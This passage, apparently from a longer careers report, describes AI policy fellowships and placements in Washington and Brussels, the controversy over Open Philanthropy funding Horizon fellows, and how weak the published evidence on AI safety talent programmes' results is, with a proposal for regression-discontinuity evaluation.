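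Horizon selects fellows through written questions, interviews, reference checks and a short paid work test. Successful applicants for 2027 train part-time and online from January to March, and finish with a weekend in Washington. In April and May they choose which hosts to approach, while Horizon makes introductions and helps them prepare for interviews. Most start work in the summer. Applications closed on 30 August 2026, almost a year before most fellows start work, but they can keep their existing jobs during the training. Horizon reports that it has more than 100 fellows and alumni, and that nearly all fellows find a host.

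Junior fellows can go only to think tanks, so a recent graduate can't use Horizon to get a placement in Congress. Their $78,000 salary appears to be an annual rate, which would come to about $39,000 for the standard six months. Fellows at every level also receive $17,000 in place of benefits, $3,000 for professional development, and up to $3,000 if they have to move.

Horizon also has two smaller programmes. According to Opportunity Desk, the AI Rapid Response Fellowship places experienced technical and policy people in executive branch offices as soon as possible to work full-time on AI security. The Career Accelerator is part-time and remote and runs from September to May, which makes it a good first option for a lawyer who can't yet leave a firm. La Follette School of Public Affairs' *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon’s AI policy Career Accelerator (virtual Sept-May)* (2026) recommends it to,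 among others, final-year students looking for a first job and mid-career professionals who need money and contacts for a transition of three to 12 months.

TechCongress works only with Congress. Roll Call reports that it has placed 140 people in 11 years, including 16 in 2026. It had aimed for 20 in that round, according to its announcement (TechCongress, 2025). Fellows spend the three weeks after orientation finding an office, and TechCongress says that every fellow so far has found one. They report to a senior member of staff and do much the same work as other staff, such as preparing hearings, drafting bills and meeting interest groups. TechCongress also says that fellows rarely get a law passed during their term, and it judges success mainly by what they learn.

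*January 2026 Congressional Innovation Fellows* lists 16 TechCongress fellows, nearly all of whom were engineers, data scientists, security specialists or technology managers. Two had political science degrees, but one of them had led teen content safety for Facebook and the other had been a technology consultant. TechCongress accepts people from legal and government jobs if they can explain difficult technical concepts. A litigator who has never worked on a technology matter would probably do better with Horizon. Eight fellows work for Democrats and six for Republicans, and the list doesn't give a party for the other two.

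### Placements in Brussels

The Talos Fellowship has trained people for European AI policy since 2022. Fellows spend eight weeks online, doing readings and writing a policy brief, then a week in Brussels meeting people who work there. Some then take a paid placement of four to six months. *Talos Fellowship* lists The Future Society, OECD.AI and the Centre for European Policy Studies as hosts. The Centre for Future Generations says in *Welcoming the October 2025 intake of Talos Fellows* that it also takes fellows and that Talos pays for the placements.

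These hosts are think tanks and an international organisation's AI policy programme, so fellows learn more about how outsiders influence the Commission than about how its officials make decisions. That is still useful preparation for a research or advocacy job in Brussels. Someone who wants to become an official could use the week there to ask officials how they got their jobs.

In a funding appeal, Talos Network put its 2026 budget at €2.5 million and the cost of one six-month junior placement at €20,000. That is about €3,300 a month, which may include overheads as well as the fellow's pay. In 2024 fellows received €2,000 a month during placements. Brussels is expensive, so applicants may want to ask about the current pay before giving up a job.

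An autumn 2026 programme linked to Talos was easier to combine with work. According to Opportunities for Youth (2026), it took about ten hours a week from 10 September to 22 October, with a session every Thursday and a week in Brussels in the middle.

| Placement | Length | Pay | Experience or degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon, junior | 6 months | $78,000 base | Usually under 3 years of work and no doctorate |
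| Horizon, fellow | 12 months, renewable | $130,000 base | 3 years of relevant work, or a doctorate |
| Horizon, senior | 12 months, renewable | $190,000 or more | Usually 12 years, with leadership experience |
| TechCongress, early-career | 10 months, with a short extension | $78,000 a year | 2 to 6 years, including graduate study |
| TechCongress, senior | 12 months, with a one-month extension | $100,600 a year | At least 8 years |
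| Talos | 4 to 6 months | Paid; ask for the current rate | An undergraduate degree |

The TechCongress pay comes from a job advert, TechCongress (2026). An early-career fellow who leaves after ten months would earn about $65,000.

### Training for people already in government

Unlike most applicants, serving officials know how their institution works and need to learn about AI. Training them costs much less than a placement because they don't need to move to another office.

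AI Safety Asia, a nonprofit starting with the Philippines and Indonesia, has piloted a 12-week fellowship for junior researchers and government staff in Southeast Asia. According to Civic Tech Field Guide's *AISA Governance Academy*, the fellowship teaches fellows to do policy research and manage major risks, and introduces them to useful contacts. The wider programme is also for mid-level and senior civil servants. Mixing researchers with officials is a good idea because a researcher can find out at once whether a ministry could use a proposal.

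Shorter courses teach less about catastrophic risk. The Dutch institute Clingendael (2026) ran a four-day online course in December 2025 for officials and diplomats from Southeast Asian states, covering subjects such as civil and military AI governance, disinformation and the use of AI in diplomacy. The Singapore Cooperation Programme advertised a five-day course, *AI for the Digital Economy*, for mid-level and senior officials in Singapore from 28 September to 2 October 2026. It focused on risk-based approaches and Singapore's own tools, with case studies of governance that supports innovation. That is useful for officials who write rules for ordinary businesses, but those who have to question a frontier developer would need something closer to the earlier self-test.

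Georgetown University's McCourt School of Public Policy runs the *Congressional Technology & Policy Fellowship* in Washington, which is open to staff of both parties who draft laws, develop policy or oversee programmes. The Foundation for American Innovation runs a fellowship for mid-career conservatives. Hammond told Transformer that the shortage of technical talent is worst on the right, so a Republican staff member who understands AI well may find it unusually easy to get a job.

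### Citizenship, clearance, location and degrees

Citizenship excludes more people than any other requirement. Most jobs in the US executive branch are open only to citizens, according to Go Government, though agencies can make exceptions for certain posts or when no qualified citizen is available. TechCongress accepts citizens and people who qualify for the DACA programme, which protects some immigrants who arrived as children. Think tanks are the most realistic hosts for permanent residents. Talos strongly prefers EU citizens because important jobs in EU institutions are closed to non-EU citizens.

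Neither TechCongress fellowship requires a security clearance, but some congressional committees handle classified material and may hesitate to take a fellow without one. Clearance can take months and is hard for a non-citizen to get, so applicants who want to work on intelligence or defence should ask each host about clearance early.

Most of these jobs are in person. TechCongress doesn't allow remote work because fellows have to accompany members to hearings and votes. It pays up to $2,000 towards moving and up to $2,000 towards the first month's housing. A parent with children at school may find a year in Washington impossible even on Horizon's salaries, in which case the Career Accelerator is the best substitute.

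Degree requirements vary. Horizon says it values ability and knowledge above formal credentials, and GovAI has no strict degree requirement for its research fellowship in Washington. Scientific societies' fellowships can be much stricter. For one physics fellowship in Congress, the University of Illinois' *Now Open* lists a doctorate in physics or a related field, or a master's degree with three years of relevant work. Lawyers without such qualifications are not eligible for programmes of this kind.

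### Applying directly

A placement isn't the only way in, and an experienced official may not need one.

The EU AI Office is part of the Commission, which often hires specialists as contract agents. They work on fixed-term contracts, normally need EU citizenship and a degree, and must pass a selection procedure. The telecoms regulator official in the earlier example could instead go to Brussels as a seconded national expert. Her own agency would keep paying her salary, and the Commission would add an allowance. She could then return home with experience of the office that supervises frontier developers. A recent graduate can apply for the Commission's five-month paid traineeship.

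The UK AI Security Institute belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so applicants have to meet the civil service's nationality rules and pass security checks. Transformer reports that the government exempted the institute from its usual pay limits to attract top talent. This probably helps technical specialists most, because AI companies can outbid the government for them. The department also has fellowships that bring people from industry into the public sector for a year. A lawyer or policy analyst can work on one of the institute's projects through GovAI's applied track before applying for a permanent job.

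US federal agencies advertise jobs on USAJOBS. Each advert has a section headed "This job is open to", which applicants should read first because it may rule them out. State governments are worth trying too, especially Illinois and New York, which need staff to carry out their new AI laws. These jobs get less attention than Washington fellowships, and a state agency may be more willing to hire a local lawyer who has never worked in AI safety.

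Nationality can determine where a candidate applies. A British barrister without a second passport can apply to the UK institute but usually not to the AI Office or a US agency, while an Irish barrister can apply to both the UK institute and the AI Office.

### The dispute over who pays

In October 2023 Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) was paying through Horizon for more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. The three senators working most closely with the majority leader on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow. A fourth senator's fellow had come directly from OpenAI.

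Critics cited by Politico objected to the funder's financial interests and to the fellows' likely effect on Congress's priorities. Dustin Moskovitz, who finances Open Philanthropy with his wife, had invested in Anthropic, and Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight said that fellows shouldn't work on issues in which their funder has a policy interest, or draft laws from which it might gain. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that the fellows would turn Congress towards speculative disasters and away from bias, misinformation and privacy. She also thought that a licensing system for advanced AI, which some of the network's experts favoured, would strengthen the largest companies.

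Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the programme had no policy goals, didn't screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks and didn't direct fellows to particular offices. Open Philanthropy's spokesman said it had played no active part in choosing, training or placing fellows, and that strict rules would burden the biggest developers most. Moskovitz promised to put any profit from Anthropic into philanthropy. Several host offices said senior staff supervised the fellows, and one senator's office said its fellow worked mainly on biotechnology.

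An Open Philanthropy document from August 2022 weakens the reply about screening. It said the fellowship would consider people who shared the funder's interest in catastrophic risks, although applicants didn't need any particular worldview. Zwetsloot also didn't say how much of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy.

But some accounts exaggerated the secrecy. Fortune (2023) described the influence as covert, although Politico had found many of the placements on Horizon's own website. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, made the better argument that paying through Horizon obscured the link to Open Philanthropy and the AI companies. He called for full disclosure.

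Members of the effective altruism community also disagreed with each other about the article. One commenter on *Politico article on Open Phil Horizon Fellowship and EA* accused Politico of a history of bad-faith coverage, but thought it worth discussing whether funders' efforts to influence AI companies from within caused problems of their own.

The arrangement is legal. Politico cites the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which lets nonprofits pay for fellows in Congress or federal agencies. Fellows in Congress also have to obey House and Senate ethics rules on gifts, solicitation and payments for speeches. TechCongress makes its fellows sign a statement that they have no conflict of interest, and the government may require them to disclose their finances. The older Health Policy Fellows programme, on which TechCongress modelled itself, is stricter. Its fellows have to step back from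 board positions and associations, stop outside research after orientation, and get permission to speak in public. All these rules deal with fellows' own interests and don't stop them from working on the subject that their programme's funder cares about most, which was Stretton's objection.

The dispute returned in autumn 2025. The Washington Examiner traced $2.9 million in initial funding for Horizon to Open Philanthropy and another $11.8 million in 2023 to Good Ventures, also run by Moskovitz and his wife. It also reported that two Horizon fellows had worked on export controls, which many effective altruists support. Banks's office didn't answer when the paper asked whether its fellow had helped shape the GAIN AI Act. Horizon said that it takes no policy positions, that its donors and fellows span the political spectrum, and that hosts decide what fellows do. By then it had placed nine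 fellows with Republicans in Congress and six with Democrats. According to fundsforNGOs, Horizon says it accepts no corporate or government money.

The party figures are evidence against partisanship, but that wasn't the critics' main concern. A funder can also influence policy without giving fellows orders. If it pays for a dozen people who specialise in one kind of risk, legislators will hear more about that risk even if every fellow follows their office's instructions. But neither newspaper identified a provision that a fellow had written for a funder's benefit, and Congress hasn't enacted the licensing plan that worried Raji. The evidence supports full disclosure, and perhaps keeping fellows off bills that would directly affect a funder's investments. It doesn't justify a ban, which would leave offices even more dependent on company briefings.

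Much larger sums have since entered AI politics. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counted over $180 million that AI developers, executives and investors gave to political groups before the midterm elections, about 12 times what the Examiner traced to Moskovitz's two organisations. The suspicion now extends beyond fellowships. Crozier's *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (2026) makes a similar charge against organisations that warn about AI's harms.

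Congress could remove much of the problem by hiring its own experts. Zwetsloot said in 2023 that he hoped programmes like his would one day be unnecessary. The Office of Technology Assessment wrote about 750 reports for Congress in 23 years before Republicans closed it in the 1990s, according to Transformer. It cost $22 million a year at the end, and one advocate of a replacement thinks a new one would need about $100 million. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute thinks privately funded fellowships do good on balance, but questions why Congress relies on them when it could hire the same people itself. He says few politicians will argue for more staff because voters think Congress already has too many.

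For now, anyone who accepts a privately funded post in a public office should find out who ultimately pays for it and tell their supervisor. Before starting, they should also ask the office's ethics adviser which bills to avoid.

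## What is known about results

Funders have put at least $70 million into programmes that train people for AI safety, according to *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Thomas-Walters, 2026). Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist who is new to the field, checked what 17 of these programmes, including BlueDot, Talos, Horizon, ERA and MATS, had published about their results. None had compared its participants with similar people who didn't take part. Only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their figures, and only one gave the full cost of each success.

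Thomas-Walters doesn't blame the programmes much, because most are small and have no staff trained in evaluation. Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that Coefficient Giving had investigated his programme in detail several times but hadn't published the results, so applicants can't use them. The audit also left out GovAI, IAPS, LawAI, TechCongress and the law schools, so the record for legal and policy training is even less complete than her figures suggest.

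### Four kinds of result

A programme can claim that participants enjoyed it, that they learned something, that they found relevant jobs, or that they did better work in those jobs. A good result of one kind doesn't guarantee the next. For example, a lawyer can enjoy a course but remember little of it, or learn a lot but find no job opening in Brussels.

Evidence of satisfaction is the easiest to collect. Talos reports that fellows consistently rate the week in Brussels as one of the most valuable parts of its fellowship. ERA's *Alumni outcomes* presents accounts by 12 fellows, out of more than 200 people ERA has supported. ERA chose the accounts, so they may not be typical, even if they are honest. The study of learners without a science background described earlier mostly measured confidence, which is closer to satisfaction than to learning.

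The best figures on learning come from a technical course. Jones (2024) reported in *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective* that half of BlueDot's participants submitted a project and that judges rated 56 percent of the projects as high quality. So 28 percent of participants produced a high-quality project, up from 15 percent on the March course. Some of the improvement may come from different marking, because BlueDot had previously relied on staff, facilitators and contacts as judges, but in June it hired people through a short work test.

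Jones said participants had learned the subject matter very well, but he rated the course only "okay" at teaching skills such as critical thinking and writing. He explained that BlueDot didn't measure careers directly because, even with perfect information about what graduates achieved and how much the course had contributed, the results would arrive slowly, as many people need more training first. BlueDot instead tracked ratings, attendance, participants' own sense of their understanding, and projects. These measures are useful for improving a course, but all of them could rise without anyone's career changing. The current governance course has no project phase, so it can't be assessed on projects, the most informative of these measures.

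Evidence that programmes improve participants' work is scarcer than evidence of other results. When MATS surveyed its alumni, 8 percent said the programme had made their publication "much higher" in quality, but they were judging their own papers. A proper test would have employers judge the work of graduates and other recruits without knowing who had attended a programme, and no programme appears to have published one.

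| Route | Satisfaction | Learning | Jobs | Better work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-study and online communities | Individual comments | Little beyond self-assessment | Individual stories | No public test |
| Short courses | Ratings and attendance | Judged projects, from a technical course | One detailed study, also of a technical course | No public test |
| Law-school and professional legal training | Selected comments | Grades, which schools rarely publish | Little or nothing | No public test |
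| Research fellowships | Testimonials | Papers and reports | Alumni profiles and surveys | Alumni's own opinions |
| Placements | Ratings and testimonials | Supervisors' private judgements | A few counts | No public test |

### Where governance and legal fellows go

According to LawAI, its former fellows have taken legal and policy jobs at the EU's AI Office, major AI developers, universities and think tanks, and some have joined its own staff. This shows that such moves are possible, but not how common they are. An applicant could ask LawAI how many fellows it has had and how many went to each kind of employer.

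GovAI describes its Washington fellowship as a way to "accelerate or launch impactful careers", but this is a statement of purpose and doesn't show whether the fellowship achieves it. In a job advert for a manager of its talent programmes, GovAI calls the way the governance field finds, develops and places people "a pressing challenge".

Thomas-Walters found a success rate of 70 percent, or 58 of 83 alumni, in one of Talos's appeals for donations. Publishing the counts is better practice than giving only a percentage. To interpret the figure, a reader would also need to know whether the 83 are all the alumni or only those Talos could trace, and whether a placement that Talos itself paid for counts as a success.

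Horizon and TechCongress claim that all or nearly all of their fellows find a host. This is evidence that the programmes are good at arranging placements, which matters to someone about to resign from a job. But the host usually gets the fellow's work without paying the salary, so a harder test is whether an employer is paying that person a year after the outside funding ends.

Clay's *Where do AI safety fellows go?* is the largest public source on governance alumni. It covers 647 profiles of alumni from nine fellowships, including 118 from GovAI, 84 from ERA, 62 from Talos and 12 from IAPS. About 80 percent of the alumni still worked in AI safety, most of them at nonprofits. Clay calls this result preliminary. He used AI tools to extract the data and his own judgement to decide who worked in the field, and he didn't give a separate figure for governance.

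The missing profiles matter more, because Clay could include only people who mentioned their fellowship on LinkedIn, who he estimates make up a third to a half of all alumni. Someone who left for a bank has less reason to mention an AI safety fellowship than someone who works at a think tank. If only 40 percent of the missing alumni were in the field, half the rate among those he found, the true figure would be 60 percent if he had found half of all alumni and about 53 percent if he had found a third. A reader of the post suggested that some senior people may have removed the fellowship from their profiles to avoid unwanted messages, which would tend to make his figure too low.

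Clay's counts of repeat fellowships are probably more reliable, because they need less judgement. After leaving, 20 percent of ERA alumni and 19 percent of Talos alumni did another fellowship, compared with 10 percent at GovAI. Thirteen people had moved directly between ERA and GovAI. A second fellowship can be useful, as Bandhan's move from LawAI to ERA was, but people planning their finances may need to allow for another temporary post.

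### BlueDot's study of its 2022 course

The most detailed public study of careers after a course covers people who took BlueDot's alignment course in 2022. That course was technical, and BlueDot has since changed its teaching substantially, so the results don't apply directly to Frontier AI Governance. The study is still useful because it distinguishes people who entered the field because of the course from those who would have entered anyway.

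BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI alignment course impact* reports that BlueDot received 450 applications for the course and made 342 offers. From the application forms and CVs, BlueDot judged that 18 of the 342 people already worked on AI safety. In early 2024 it surveyed the alumni and searched LinkedIn, personal websites and blogs for signs of such work. It concluded that 123 now worked on AI safety about full-time, 105 more than before.

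BlueDot then reread what the 105 had written before the course. Of these, 85 already wanted to work in AI safety and had tentative plans to do so. BlueDot claims only to have helped them find good roles sooner and do better in them. The other 20 had planned a different career or had no career plan. BlueDot compared what they had written with what they did later, read their survey answers, and concluded that most of them would not have been in the field without the course. At the end of the post, however, it says this of all 20.

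BlueDot's headline figure of 37 percent is also slightly off, since 123 out of 342 is 36 percent. The 342 are people who received offers, and BlueDot admits that in 2022 it didn't know who attended each session. 123 is 37 percent of about 332, so perhaps a few people never started.

| Group | People | Share of 342 | Cost for each, at £440 per student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working on AI safety by 2024 | 123 | 36% | £1,200 |
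| Of these, new since the course began | 105 | 31% | £1,400 |
| Credited to the course in BlueDot's conclusion | 20 | 5.8% | £7,500 |
| The smallest number that is "most of the 20" | 11 | 3.2% | £13,700 |

The counterfactual share is therefore at most about a sixth of the headline figure. The course could still be worthwhile, because even £13,700 is a modest price for a career change if the course caused it.

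The estimate of 20 could be too high or too low, because a plan written on an application form is weak evidence of what a person would have done two years later. It is too high if some of the 20 would have changed their plans without the course. This is plausible, because they were already interested enough to apply for a course on AI alignment, and the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 made many people think about AI for the first time. The estimate is too low if some of the 85 would have given up without the course.

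BlueDot could have checked the course's effect by running the same online search for the 108 applicants it turned down. If a similar share of the strongest rejected applicants had entered AI safety, the course would deserve less credit. BlueDot doesn't appear to have published a later study of this kind, and Jones's 2024 retrospective doesn't trace careers.

### The headline percentages

The first claim newcomers to BlueDot see is that 25 percent of graduates "land impactful roles" within six months. Thomas-Walters complains that BlueDot doesn't define an impactful role, say how many graduates it counted or explain its method.

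The meaning of the 25 percent figure depends on which jobs and which participants BlueDot counts. According to the same web page, BlueDot has more than 10,000 alumni, and only a few thousand people are working to make AI go well. If the 25 percent applied to all alumni, more than 2,500 of them would have found such roles, which would be a large part of the field. Either BlueDot counts a wider range of jobs, including in biosecurity, or the figure covers only some of its courses. It also excludes people who didn't graduate. On the June 2024 course, 67 percent of participants attended session 8. If a quarter of those who attended it found a role, and nobody else did, the rate for everyone who started would be about 17 percent. Applicants need this lower rate, because they don't know in advance whether they will finish.

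MATS publishes more detail. Zurek cites its report that 80 percent of participants from before 2025 went on to work in AI safety and that 10 percent founded an organisation. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, 2024) gives an older figure of 78 percent, based on a survey of the first four cohorts that 72 people answered, a response rate of 46 percent. The 78 percent included interns and people doing independent research.

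Those numbers imply about 157 alumni, of whom about 56 reported working in the field. The true share would be 36 percent if no nonrespondents worked in it and 90 percent if all of them did. It is probably well inside that range, but the survey alone can't show where. The agreement between MATS's figure and Clay's adds less support than it seems to, because both methods tend to miss people who have left.

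In its analysis of a 2025 alumni survey with 123 replies, MATS describes the sample as heavily skewed towards engaged and successful alumni, and treats the results as an upper bound. It writes that alumni credited their success mainly to contacts and a stronger CV, and named skills less often. This doesn't match its table, where greater research or technical skill comes first (32 mentions), followed by a stronger CV (30), contacts (24) and a mentor's reference (21). Either way, much of what alumni valued was help in getting noticed by employers. MATS is mainly a technical programme, so these results may not hold for the few policy fellows it takes.

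More modest claims can be more useful. ARENA, a technical bootcamp, reported that four of the roughly 27 participants in its autumn 2025 course had confirmed offers of full-time technical safety work starting within four months. Readers can tell what ARENA counted as a success and when it counted, though some of the four may have been continuing earlier work.

Outside assessment can also lower expectations. When assessors have tried to count only people who wouldn't otherwise have joined the field, their estimates so far have been nearer to one in 15 than to four in five. Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, which the camp paid for, estimated that 5 to 10 percent of participants in the mainly technical program plausibly become AI safety researchers. This is close to BlueDot's 5.8 percent, although the methods differ.

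### Why good outcomes prove little alone

Much of the gap between those figures comes from selection effects. A programme that admits people who would have succeeded anyway will have successful alumni even if it teaches them nothing. Jamie Bernardi, who helped run BlueDot's early courses, observed in 2024 that "people take your course because they're already interested in the topic". In MATS's alumni survey, Thomas-Walters similarly points out that 30 percent of respondents said they would have taken part without a stipend, and people that keen would probably have looked for another way into the field.

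Kidd objected that MATS mainly tries to speed up careers, and doesn't need every fellow to be someone who would otherwise have stayed out of the field. This is a fair aim, since a lawyer who joins the AI Office in 2027 instead of 2029 can spend two more years checking developers' documents. But readers may take a placement percentage to mean that the programme brought in people who would otherwise have stayed out, which is a different claim. A programme can support the claim that it speeds up careers by recording how long its graduates take to find their first relevant job and comparing that with other applicants.

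If a think tank would otherwise have hired someone equally good, a fellowship that helps a participant get the job changes who is hired without adding to the field's work. Funders should care about this, though applicants may reasonably not. Participants rarely know who came second, so asking them can't establish whether the think tank had an equally good alternative. The closest evidence Thomas-Walters found was from 80,000 Hours, which described 15 cases in which organisations hired people they "weren't otherwise exploring".

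### A fair test

Programmes already hold most of the data for a better study. Suppose a governance fellowship scores applicants out of 100 and admits everyone with at least 75. An applicant who scored 76 is probably much like one who scored 74, and a different reader might have reversed their marks. The fellowship can check how many people just above and just below the line have relevant jobs 18 months after the decision. If 50 percent of those above the line do, and only 30 percent of those below, the programme probably caused much of the difference. Statisticians call this a regression discontinuity design, and researchers have used it to study early-career science grants.

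Thomas-Walters proposes counting full-time AI safety jobs, which an assessor can usually find online without a survey. The programme should publish its definition of a relevant job before anyone looks at the results. Ideally, the person who classifies the jobs shouldn't know who was admitted. Applicants supplied their data for a selection decision, so to use it to measure results, a programme would legally need their consent or a documented case for a legitimate interest. It should also remove names before the analysis.

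The design has some real weaknesses:

- **The best participants.** Someone who works with the bootcamp organiser ML4Good argued that the top three people in a class of 15 often achieve more than the other 12 together, and a comparison near the line ignores them. Thomas-Walters answered that the strongest people are the most likely to succeed without help. Neither had data, but for an ordinary applicant the result near the line is the relevant one.
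- **Mentors' choices.** At MATS and Pivotal, mentors' preferences decide many places, so a total score may not predict who gets in. In that case an assessor could compare people on the same mentor's list who narrowly did and didn't receive an offer.
- **Other programmes.** A rejected applicant may join a rival fellowship. The comparison then measures the advantage of this fellowship over the next best option. That suits an applicant with several offers, but it could make fellowships in general look less useful than they are.

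A lottery among equally good applicants would provide more convincing evidence. Kidd opposed one for MATS because its mentors are volunteers who want to choose their own fellows, and because the results would take 6 to 18 months to appear when advanced AI may be only a few years away. These objections have some merit for a fellowship, but a free online course could easily offer places to borderline applicants by lottery. Comparing past applicants also avoids both problems, since the programme doesn't have to change anything.

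### How many people a test needs

A single cohort is usually too small. For a comparison of two equal groups, the approximate number of people needed in each is:

n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the share with relevant jobs among people who missed out, and p₂ is the share among those admitted. The 7.85 comes from the conventional choices of 5 percent significance and 80 percent power. At 5 percent significance, a programme with no effect would still appear to work in about 5 percent of studies. With 80 percent power, the study would detect a real difference of the stated size four times out of five.

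To detect a rise from 30 to 50 percent, the calculation is:

7.85 × (0.21 + 0.25) ÷ 0.04 ≈ 90

So the study needs about 90 people just above the line and 90 just below it. Smaller effects need far more.

| Share with relevant jobs | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| Rises from 30% to 60% | About 40 |
| Rises from 30% to 50% | About 90 |
| Rises from 30% to 40% | About 350 |
| Rises from 30% to 36% | About 960 |

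The last row shows roughly the effect BlueDot credited to its 2022 course, since BlueDot's total would have been 30 percent instead of 36 without the 20 people. BlueDot has thousands of alumni, so it is one of the few providers that could look for an effect that small.

Fellowships are harder to evaluate because their cohorts are small. GovAI's winter 2026 cohort in London had 36 fellows. If GovAI compared them with 36 applicants who narrowly missed selection, it would have only about a 40 percent chance of detecting a real rise from 30 to 50 percent. The comparison would also include fellows who were well above the admission cutoff. If a third of each cohort were close to the cutoff, GovAI would gain 12 suitable fellows per cohort and need eight cohorts to reach 90.

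Pooling records across programmes would be faster. The two GovAI cohorts described earlier, the 2026 IAPS fellows and ERA's summer fellows in governance had 97 people in total. If a third of them were near the line, three such years would be enough, and the programmes could use past records instead of waiting. They would have to agree on what counts as a relevant job, and the result wouldn't show which programme worked best.

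A small study that finds no clear effect doesn't prove that a programme is useless, because it may have had too few participants to detect one. The programme should therefore publish the range of effects consistent with its data. ML4Good may be the first to report a comparison. After the audit appeared, it published an assessment with a response rate and a cost for each outcome, and said it would aim to follow up rejected applicants from its next cohort. It also runs a governance and strategy track, so the results could cover people who are not engineers, though probably too few to analyse separately.

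### What nobody has published

Even a perfect test of a fellowship would not show a lawyer how many jobs there are. Zurek found "close to zero" public information about what policy and governance organisations need to hire for, and the employer interviews by MATS, described earlier, fill only a little of this gap. Zurek guesses that fellowships produce several hundred governance graduates a year, but nobody outside the employers can say whether there are 50 suitable vacancies for them or 500.

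Zurek lists other gaps. Foundations other than Coefficient Giving haven't published their hiring needs. Nobody has good recent figures for how many people work full-time on AI safety, and the best estimate she found dates from 2023. There is also little information on whether the field has enough leaders, whether incubators can find enough founders, and how better AI models will change the skills that employers want. She warns that much of her review depends on a few organisations that publish a lot, especially MATS and Coefficient Giving.

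Employers could easily fill some of these gaps. Thomas-Walters suggests recording how long vacancies stay open, how often they are advertised again, how many people apply, and why searches fail. She also suggests asking managers who have just hired someone who else was on the final list, and what the organisation would have done if the successful candidate hadn't applied. A few dozen answers from think tanks, regulators and developers would be more useful to a career changer than another alumni survey.

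For now, an applicant can collect a rough version of this information by counting the governance vacancies on a job board once a week for two months and noting which ones reappear. This would show which kinds of employer are having trouble hiring. It would miss jobs filled through personal contacts, so the applicant could also ask two or three recent recruits how they heard about their jobs.

### Questions to ask a programme

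Most programmes answer emails from applicants, and these questions should fit in one.

1. **How many people started, and how many finished?** A rate for graduates alone hides those who dropped out.
2. **How many of them did you trace?** If half of the alumni didn't reply, ask what the programme knows about them.
3. **What counts as a relevant job?** Ask specifically about internships, further fellowships, unpaid research and jobs that people already held.
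4. **When did you count?** Someone who has a contract on the last day may not have one a year later.
5. **What happened to people like me?** A law graduate should ask for the results of lawyers, and someone with no connections in the field should ask about people who arrived without any.
6. **Who paid for the job?** A post that the programme funds is different from one in an employer's own budget.
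7. **What happened to applicants you nearly accepted?** Few programmes will know, but the answer will show whether they have thought about it.
8. **Can I speak to a former participant who left the field?** Almost any programme can produce a happy graduate. Someone who left can explain what the programme didn't prepare them for.

Comparing the answers with the programme's older adverts and reports also helps, because Thomas-Walters found that several organisations gave different figures in different places. If a programme has taken only 12 lawyers, a list of what all 12 are doing now is better evidence than a percentage.
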